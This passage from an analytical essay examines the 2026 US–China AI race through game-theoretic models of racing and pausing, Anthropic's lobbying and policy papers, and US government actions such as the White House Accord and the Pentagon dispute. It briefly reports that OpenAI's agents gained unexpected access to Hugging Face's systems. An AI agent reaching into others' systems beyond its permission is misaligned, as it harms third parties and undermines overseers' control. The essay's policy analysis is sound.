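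Other critics think the plans are too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that Amodei's measures would not stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", and the arithmetic of four to six turns a year supports this. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so approving models one by one could end up endorsing reckless companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence and to pause advanced development until there are comprehensive federal rules. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such AI first and its benefits are great. He also believes it can be built safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to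 believe otherwise. According to thezvi, Amodei does not explain why he is so confident or how he would discover that he was wrong.

The most damaging evidence about motives concerns lobbying. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI said he agreed with much of the November essay, but that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams describes it as an industry draft from October that would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. The essay takes nearly the opposite position. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with it. A company that merely wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would have no reason to ask for either.

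Bullock thinks Anthropic should be "judged on the basis of its actions", and proposes that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and ask the company to support it. That would be a better test than guessing what Amodei believes, because a person can sincerely fear losing control of AI and still prefer the remedies that suit his company.

### The lead that Anthropic wants to keep

Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts safer practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. This works best if Anthropic is the leading company, but Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's goals for the United States raise the same problem on a larger scale.

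Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, three weeks before the essay on self-improvement, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens export controls, stops Chinese companies from distilling American models and speeds up the use of AI in democracies, which gives it a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the other, it leaves these gaps open, Chinese laboratories catch up or overtake it, and authoritarian governments shape the rules. Anthropic's concern is the Chinese Communist Party rather than the Chinese people. It cites the party's use of AI for censorship and for surveillance in Xinjiang, and warns that powerful models could automate repression that now depends on human enforcers.

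The paper also argues for an American lead on safety grounds. If Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A large lead would relieve that pressure, and Anthropic believes it would also make China more willing to discuss safety. The paper adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

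A country that is ahead in AI can slow down to make time for safety work, and the extra time it gains equals its lead, whatever speed it slows to. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 24 months, during which American laboratories make 12 months' worth of progress, so they gain 12 extra months for safety work. The lead that Anthropic wants by 2028 would therefore provide the extra "year or two" that Amodei wants for alignment. Today's lead of six to twelve months would provide at most half as much.

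But the United States would have to use up its lead to get that time. The paper also gives other reasons to want the lead, including military advantage and the power to set rules, and these require keeping it. Unless China slows down too, each month of the lead can be used up to get that time or kept for these other purposes, but not both. A government that thinks like Trump or Sacks would want to keep the lead, and could quote much of Anthropic's paper in support.

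Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that Amodei has shown what a lead in AI would achieve. A small lead in models does not automatically bring military dominance, because factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. Finally, he asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. In its paper, Anthropic expects China to become more cooperative, but China might instead decide that it must catch up whatever the consequences.

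Anthropic's work for the American government gives Beijing another reason for suspicion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports from June 2026 that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. That same month, Anthropic asked for the option of a pause that laboratories in several countries would join.

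## When a state that wants to win would still choose to slow down

A government that wants to stay ahead has to weigh how much of its lead a delay would use up against the harm the delay would prevent. If every American laboratory waited six weeks and Chinese laboratories lost no time, the wait would use up 12 to 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead.

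The longer wait would also recur with every generation of models. If American companies built two generations a year and got nothing done while they waited, they would lose 120 to 180 days a year, and the lead would last between one and three years. They would probably lose less, because engineers could work on other things and Chinese laboratories would have fewer new models to copy.

Whether the delay is worth this sacrifice depends on how dangerous the race is and on what the rival does. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have built several models of the problem.

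### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c, which reflects its talent and money, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (certain disaster) and 1 (no risk). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as disaster.

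Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the solution for teams that know one another's capabilities:

winner's safety level = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the runner-up. To see why, suppose the leader chooses a safety level s. The runner-up can overtake by going just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can afford to be that careful and no more. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety level is 0.25, and the probability of disaster is 75 percent.

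Doubling the lead to 0.4 reduces that probability to 50 percent, which supports Anthropic's argument that a large American lead would leave more room for safety. But halving enmity to 0.4 has the same effect. Measures that increase the lead may also increase enmity, as export controls plausibly do. If both rise by a fifth, the winner is no more careful than before.

Adding competitors raises the risk because the average gap between the top two shrinks. If capabilities range evenly from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 0.8, the average risk of disaster is 79 percent with two teams and 84 percent with three. These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody can measure a team's capability relative to how much of it the team would give up to be fully safe.

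### Two states that can race or pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence between two states. It replaces enmity with two quantities. W, the winner's advantage, is what a state loses if its rival wins safely, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the whole value of winning). C is the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. A state therefore gets 1 − W if its rival wins safely and −C if control is lost.

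Each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which the model treats as perfectly safe. A state that pauses can still win, so "pausing" here is closer to careful development than to a halt. If both states make the same choice, the leading one wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where exp is the exponential function, Δ is the state's lead, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Economists call such a formula a contest function. When the states are level, P is one half. Racing against a rival that pauses counts as an extra 0.15 of lead, which at σ = 0.1 raises a level state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

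The result is a pair of thresholds for C. Below the lower one, a state does best to race whatever its rival does. Above the upper one, it does best to pause whatever its rival does. In between, it does best to match its rival. For two level states, the paper's formulas give these values:

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Always race if C is below | Always pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
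| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both thresholds fall when winning matters less. Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power more by spreading a technology than by inventing it, which implies that a state gives up little by slowing down. Uncertainty also lowers the thresholds, because it makes a short sprint less likely to decide who wins.

A state has less reason to race when it is ahead, since it will probably win anyway, and more when it is behind. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the boost from racing, the leader now pauses even against a racing rival if C is above 1.4, while the laggard races against a pausing leader unless C is above 3.6. For any C between those values, the leader pauses while its rival races. American officials fear this outcome, but the leader still has a 62 percent chance of winning and prefers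 those odds to the added risk of catastrophe.

### A worked example

A simpler example shows how much depends on the estimate of risk. Its numbers are invented, and it departs from the paper by letting every racer add danger, whether or not it wins. Two level states face a winner's advantage of 0.8, so a safe loss pays 0.2. A state that races alone wins 90 percent of the time, and otherwise each wins half the time. Each racer independently adds a 15 percent risk, which makes the total 27.75 percent if both race. A state can then expect these payoffs:

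| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.60 | 0.238 − 0.15C |
| **State races** | 0.782 − 0.15C | 0.4335 − 0.2775C |

The lower left cell, for instance, is 0.85 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2) − 0.15C. Racing is better as long as C is below about 1.21 if the rival pauses, or about 1.53 if the rival races.

At C = 1, both states race and get 0.16 each, although they would get 0.60 each if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to pause is worthless unless somebody can enforce it. At C = 1.4, each state does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. If the rival pauses, a state gets 0.60 by pausing and 0.57 by racing, and if the rival races, it gets 0.03 by pausing and 0.05 by racing. The two states then need only convince each other that they will pause. Above C = 1.53, each would pause even if the other raced.

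If p is the risk that each racer adds, the thresholds are

- 0.32/p − 0.92 if the rival pauses
- 0.32/p − 0.60 if the rival races

A state gains 0.32 by racing, because racing raises its chance of winning by 40 percentage points and winning instead of losing is worth 0.8. If p is 2 percent instead of 15 percent, the thresholds rise to about 15.1 and 15.4.

A government and a laboratory that want the same things can therefore disagree only because they estimate the risk differently. Suppose both put C at 5. A laboratory that thinks each racer adds a 15 percent risk wants its country to pause even if China races. A government that thinks each racer adds 2 percent wants to race even if China pauses. Either would change its mind if its estimate reached about 5.5 percent. Trump's belief that the laboratories' warnings are a hoax amounts to a p near zero, which makes racing the right choice for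 almost any C. A better-designed treaty would not change the mind of someone with that estimate, though better evidence about the danger might.

That evidence is poor. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disastrous outcome. Many different averages would fit those answers, which are also opinions rather than measurements.

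Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger of losing control. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the creation of AI safety institutes. But Trump revoked another of their examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, when he returned to office in January 2025, and the American safety institute has since been renamed and given the task of defending American dominance. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's model shows that a state could rationally choose to pause, but the evidence that one will soon do so is weaker.

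### Whether a second racer adds danger

In the worked example, a state pauses alone once C exceeds 1.53. With the same numbers, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give thresholds of 1.37 and 17.1. The upper one is so much higher because only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe in their model. If the rival is racing and will probably win, the world already faces the rival's 15 percent risk, and a state that stays out hardly reduces it.

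This assumption fits a catastrophe that only the first superintelligence could cause, but not accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which any laboratory with capable agents might suffer. If most of the danger comes from such accidents, two racers are more dangerous than one, and a state has more reason to hold back. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might carry on and add to the risk.

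Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion by assuming that the race is already under way, that the loser gets practically nothing, and that the danger is the same whoever deploys first. If the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent and C is the harm it would do, deploying first has an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C, and letting the rival go first has one of 0 − 0.15C. The expected harm is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice. At C = 100 the payoffs are −14.15 and −15, so a rational state deploys first even though it expects a terrible result.

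Tan's model of investment timing is more elaborate than this illustration, but it depends on the same cancellation. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Smaller disasters would not stop the race either, because they would not reduce the prize for winning.

The arithmetic is correct, but the harm from a catastrophe cancels out only if waiting leaves the danger unchanged. It doesn't cancel out if the rival also slows down, if safety researchers use the extra time well, or if having one fewer racer makes accidents less likely. Tan contrasts the result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which cooperation is stable if the harm is great enough. Players in the RAND model choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already racing and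 assume that the opponent will accelerate. If this difference explains the contrasting results, fear of catastrophe does more to encourage cooperation early in a race than late.

Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage and sharing the prize. Liability would have to deter developers in advance, because nobody could collect damages after an existential disaster. No court could impose it on the United States or China. Sharing the prize is easier to imagine between states. Bova and colleagues calculate what happens when companies pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes. If companies pledge half, and mind giving the money away a fifth as much as they mind a disaster, their effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.44. With a lead of 0.2, the winner's safety level then rises from 0.25 to 0.45. A country could similarly offer its rival a share of the medicines or computing power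 that its AI made possible, but the rival would have to believe that a state that had just won everything would keep its word. Bova and colleagues note that even a company might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

### Slowing down when the rival can respond

The states in Roussel's model choose once, but real governments and companies can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this for two firms that care only about profit. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

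Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a constant speed g, below 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. A firm level with safety research can advance at speed g and run no risk, or it can race at speed 1.

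When both race, the faster growth is worth (1 − g)(α − β) to each, since the rival's progress reduces the gain. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α. The outcome depends on how these amounts compare with the hazard, which is roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time during a race. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Hazard | What can last | In the example |
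|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Above 1 |

The middle row describes the same trust problem as C = 1.4 in the worked example. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that keep pace with it give up very little growth. A government that wants to win could therefore fund safety research so that it gives up less by slowing down.

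But when one firm starts ahead in the pacing outcome, it gives up its lead by letting the other race until it catches up. A company that cares about profit may accept this to avoid disaster. A government whose goal is to stay ahead would want both countries to slow down equally, but in this model the firm that is behind has no reason to do so.

The leader also waits only if safety research is not too far behind. If it is far behind, models that are already too capable stay dangerous during a pause, so a long wait sacrifices growth without removing much of the danger soon, and the leader prefers to keep racing. A government that waits for overwhelming evidence before slowing down could find that slowing down is no longer in its interest.

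Fudenberg and Koh also examine hidden progress. If each firm sees its rival's models only after a lag, a cheat can race undetected for that long and build a lead of (1 − g) times the lag. With a six-month lag and g = 0.5, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing can collapse if the lag is too long. With the values above, the paper's illustrative discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable lag about seven times as long, so firms that are more afraid can manage with less inspection. Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag between companies, but the United States and China have nothing comparable.

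*Racing to the precipice* reaches the opposite conclusion about openness, that the danger can rise as teams learn more about one another. The two results are compatible because teams that choose only once can use the information to work out how much safety to give up, while firms that keep watching each other can use it to catch cheating. Openness therefore helps rivals protect an understanding they already have, but may do harm if they have none.

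### What a common speed limit could achieve

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the benefit of slowing down. The model follows three American laboratories from the point at which AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Both figures are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half of their compute on making models more capable, and set the strength of commercial competition in the model to produce that share. From these assumptions, Gan uses the model to estimate what the laboratories would do under other rules.

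| | Months to the end point | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 | 75% |
| All three race but spend 25% of compute on safety instead of 5% | 16 | 54% |
| One adopts the slowest pace below, the others respond | 20 for the others | 57% |
| A common limit delays all three by at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| A common limit is set for the laboratories' joint benefit | 69 | 6% |

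The laboratories race because each gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger it adds to the industry. A racing laboratory would delay another month only if doing so removed 33 times as much danger as a common rule would require.

In the model, near racing speed, the probability of catastrophe falls by about two percentage points for each month later that all three laboratories arrive. A six-week delay would reduce it by about three points but use up 12 to 23 percent of the American lead. When Gan instead assumes that racing carries a 25 percent risk, the same delay reduces the probability by a little under two points.

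Restraint by one laboratory lowers the risk by 18 points here, more than one would expect from Anthropic's argument for staying in the race. This is partly because the other two laboratories cut the share of compute they use for capabilities from 50 to 35 percent. The reduction is still only about a quarter of the reduction under the common limit.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit speed, so each laboratory still gains as much by hurrying. Even if the audits led all of them to put five times as much compute into safety, they would also put more into capabilities, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. With the same safety effort and a common speed limit, it would be 4 percent. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, the laboratories would lose 26 to 34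 percent of the benefit by racing faster.

This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that faster safety research encourages restraint. In their model, faster safety research lets a firm develop more quickly without any risk. In Gan's model, more safety knowledge reduces the danger but never removes it, and there is less to gain by waiting as the danger shrinks. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether researchers can ever declare a given level of capability safe.

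Gan also finds that if every laboratory immediately published what it learned about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common limit. This is awkward for a government that wants a lead, because China would learn the same things. Gan acknowledges that the model leaves out foreign rivals, and those rivals are why Washington would be unlikely to choose this remedy.

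The 69 months should not be taken literally, because laboratories would have to cut capability research to 0.06 percent of their compute to take that long. The finding that separate laboratories go faster than they would choose to go together is more robust, and also holds in the 25 percent case. However, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, so it is of little use to an official who thinks the risk is 2 percent.

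### How people behave in a laboratory race

All of these models assume that players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play an online race in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize. The winner could then lose everything in a setback. The risk of this grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

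The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk, which they measured beforehand, did not predict Unsafe choices either.

The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002). A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it 65 percent of the time. Players thus tended to copy their rivals, much as states do in the models when the danger is moderate.

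The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had last chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. By the same estimate, falling back one step would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to 57 percent. But the effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice (p = 0.113). It also disappeared among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

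The experiment also left out shared harm, the feature that matters most in the theoretical dispute. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas losing control of AI could hurt everyone. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people ignore a shared catastrophe, as Tan's model predicts. Online volunteers playing for small sums are also a poor stand-in for governments. Still, if officials behave at all like these volunteers, a visible act of restraint by one country may influence the other more than a new estimate of the danger would.

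### When a country is not one player

The models of racing states treat each country as a single player with one set of aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also has to win elections every four years, which favours policies with quick results. In the worked example, a president who counts every benefit of winning but only half the harm of a catastrophe, because it might happen under a successor, would race whenever C was below 2.4, instead of below 1.2.

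Countries also have several laboratories, and others could join the race. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Snidal argued that relative gains matter less when there are more than two competitors, but his argument concerns states that can choose among partners, whereas each additional competitor in a race for a single prize is another that might win it.

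None of these models lets a state sabotage or attack its rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race makes war more likely, partly because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may overestimate its own strength and expect to win. If this is right, racing is more dangerous than these models imply, even for a state that does not fear losing control of AI.

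A laboratory's interests also differ from those of its government. Anthropic cares a great deal whether it or OpenAI wins, but Washington cares much less. A speed limit for all American laboratories would keep each of them from falling behind the others, and the United States would lose only time against China. A government that wants to win could therefore accept a common limit at home more easily than a laboratory could accept slowing down alone.

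Washington and a laboratory may also differ over how bad a Chinese victory would be. In the worked example, halving the winner's advantage to 0.4 lowers the thresholds from 1.21 and 1.53 to about 0.11 and 0.27. A laboratory that minded a Chinese victory half as much as Washington does would want to pause at almost any C, even if both agreed that each racer adds a 15 percent risk. An official therefore cannot tell just from a laboratory's request for a slowdown whether the laboratory knows more about the danger or cares less about a Chinese victory. Anthropic has said publicly that it wants a larger American lead, which is some evidence against the second explanation in its case.

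## Where governments and laboratories have clashed

In 2026 the US government and the laboratories clashed over how fast to develop AI, who may have access to the strongest models, and what the armed forces may do with them. The government declined to slow development. But it used strong legal powers against Anthropic twice, once to end foreigners' access to two models and once to exclude the company from military work.

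### The refusal to slow down

*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July, 1,134 people who work at AI laboratories wrote to the US government asking it to create tools for pacing AI. In September, Amodei also asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Trump responded on 13 September. "We can put guardrails," he said, but he thought that "negative forces" were raising the subject and warning of "things that won't happen". *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026) reports that within a day he said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president".

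These answers are not quite consistent. If the dangers will not happen, AI does not need a smart president as a guardrail. That guardrail would also last only until January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

David Sacks, who is no longer Trump's chief adviser on AI, rejected the case for an antitrust waiver when he told frightened companies that they needed nobody's permission to slow down. A company acting alone doesn't need permission, but the waiver was meant for joint action, which antitrust law might forbid. The administration could not have removed that legal risk completely. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge an arrangement, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, and only Congress can exempt the companies from the law.

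Sacks has a better argument against compulsory approval of models. In August he attacked a proposal, which he attributed to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China won, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Whether he is right depends on how long the wait would be. He pointed out that drug and aircraft regulators can take years, several times longer than an American lead of six to twelve months. A two-week test would hardly matter. Congress could set a deadline after which a model counts as approved, though officials might then have to let through models they had not finished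 testing. An antitrust waiver would not create a queue for approval.

### The White House Accord

About two weeks after refusing to slow down, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. The companies promised to control and audit themselves. On 3 December they met officials to set dates, and CNA lists what the White House announced besides the internal teams and outside auditors that are due by the end of the year:

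- By 31 December 2026, each company announces how it will monitor the alignment of its models, so that they do not access "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".
- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for these controls.
- By the same date, an independent committee of each board "will aim to" meet and review whether the company is complying.

Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes the Accord as nonbinding. A company that missed a date would risk embarrassment but no fine. The auditor would work for the company it audits, and the committee would belong to the board that oversees that company's managers. Such an arrangement can still be useful, as in financial accounting, but accountants who certify false accounts face regulators and courts, and the Accord provides for neither.

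The laboratories' fear did influence the text. Its reference to "unexpected" access to other people's systems fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. But the laboratories got a weak form of the checks they wanted. No milestone mentions antitrust law or limits how fast a company may develop its models, so Trump kept the pace he wanted.

The government's own tests are harder to assess. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it. Without the published text, companies cannot show the public that they have met the standard.

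### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its main task is to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton must also draw up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The same office is therefore responsible for keeping America ahead and for planning against the dangers, though Trump's announcement put America's lead first.

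Michael, the Force's vice chair, said on 4 November that within a week or two it would publish all the laws and regulations that already apply to American laboratories. He wanted the public to trust the companies, and warned that otherwise "535 legislators" (the members of Congress) might write a regulation "that could kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. His remarks suggest that the Force exists partly to make new legislation unnecessary.

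The Justice Department announced its own task force the next day. The task force will coordinate prosecutions that involve AI, keep in touch with the Super Intelligence Force, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The Justice Department and Ferguson's commission both enforce antitrust law, so they are best placed to tell companies how the government would treat a joint slowdown, but the six tasks in the department's memorandum do not include giving that guidance.

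The White House has also moved closer to the officials who test AI models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, is now called CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in the name. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A short chain of command helps in an emergency, but it also makes it easier for a president who thinks the dangers are a hoax to ignore or soften an unwelcome test result, and outsiders would have trouble finding out.

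### What the new Congress can change

Amodei's proposals of 30 November call for a law. Common Dreams reports that Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence outright, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." The White House's next public step was the meeting of 3 December, which set dates for the voluntary Accord but produced no bill.

Trump can veto a bill, so the number of Republicans who would support it matters a great deal. The table uses the seat counts in the roundup by Lau and colleagues and assumes every Democrat votes in favour.

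| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats from January 2027 | at least 259 | 56 |
| Votes to pass a bill | 218 | 60, to end a filibuster |
| Republicans needed to pass it | 0 | 4 |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed to override | up to 31 | 11 |

Four Republican senators could be persuaded to back a law on AI. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, a podcast host who favours a slowdown, names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as leaders of the push to act on AI. Winning eleven would mean persuading a quarter of all Republican senators to defy their own president. Wiblin thinks a strong law could not win that many at today's level of concern, and that one weak enough to win them might not be worth passing. He also cites polls in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want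 safety rules even if these slow development.

Congress can still do a lot despite the veto. It can pass measures that both parties already support and attach others to the defence bill, which a president would find hard to refuse to sign. The Senate can question or reject nominees for posts that deal with AI. Both chambers can also hold hearings without the president's approval. Wiblin would ask laboratory staff under oath how much compute their current training runs use, and what evidence Anthropic has that more self-improvement is safe. Officials debating a slowdown can measure the lead but not the danger, and the answers might partly fill that gap.

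The FRONTIER Act is the bill closest to Amodei's request. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking it to require audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement and to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not accepted the changes. Disagreement over state laws could stop any bill from passing. Industry wants one national standard, but Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to a proposal that would stop states from acting for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

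### The order that cut off foreigners

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export-control law allowed this because it treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the stated grounds as "undefined national security concerns". According to Garekar, officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

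Garekar calls the result a ban, probably because an online service that does not check passports cannot quickly exclude only foreigners. The order came in the same month that Amodei asked for compulsory tests and Anthropic asked for the option of a pause. The government could stop a model overnight, but there was no published test that the model had failed or standard that it had to meet.

Anthropic and the government agreed that such models can be dangerous. In April the company itself had held back an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which had found more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagreed about who should decide and on what evidence. The state's concern prevailed at once, and the government lifted the ban after a couple of weeks.

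William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, wrote CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* while the order was in force. He expected Anthropic to add defences and tests until officials were satisfied, but doubted that any such fix would last. He argues that controls that are too loose let dangerous technology reach an adversary, while controls that are too strict cost American companies revenue and drive buyers to other suppliers. He says overly strict controls have already had this effect on night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption.

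The second risk is unusually large for AI because a foreign company that loses Claude overnight can download a Chinese model that nobody can withdraw. The order therefore worked against the government's other policy of making foreign customers depend on American technology. The damage was limited because the order didn't last long, but customers now know they can lose access.

The order did little to control the pace of AI development, because it restricted who could use two finished models but let Anthropic go on training the next one. If the company's foreign employees also lost access, its research may have slowed, but only as a side effect.

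By the end of June the administration was proposing to vet new models. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some people in the industry, who had backed Trump because he promised to leave them alone, were yearning for Biden-style regulation. Companies can plan around a written rule, even one they dislike, more easily than around an order issued on a Friday afternoon.

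### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on military use

The longest dispute concerned what the armed forces may do with Claude. The Pentagon wanted it for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused two of them, mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and he did so formally four days later, on 3 March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Because of the label, which normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries, Anthropic lost its military contracts, and other contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

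Hegseth relied on two laws at once, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to two judges; yes, according to the third |
| Ruling | August: unlawful, and retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | 25 September: lawful |

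Either law is enough to keep Claude out, so the government "only had to win once" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

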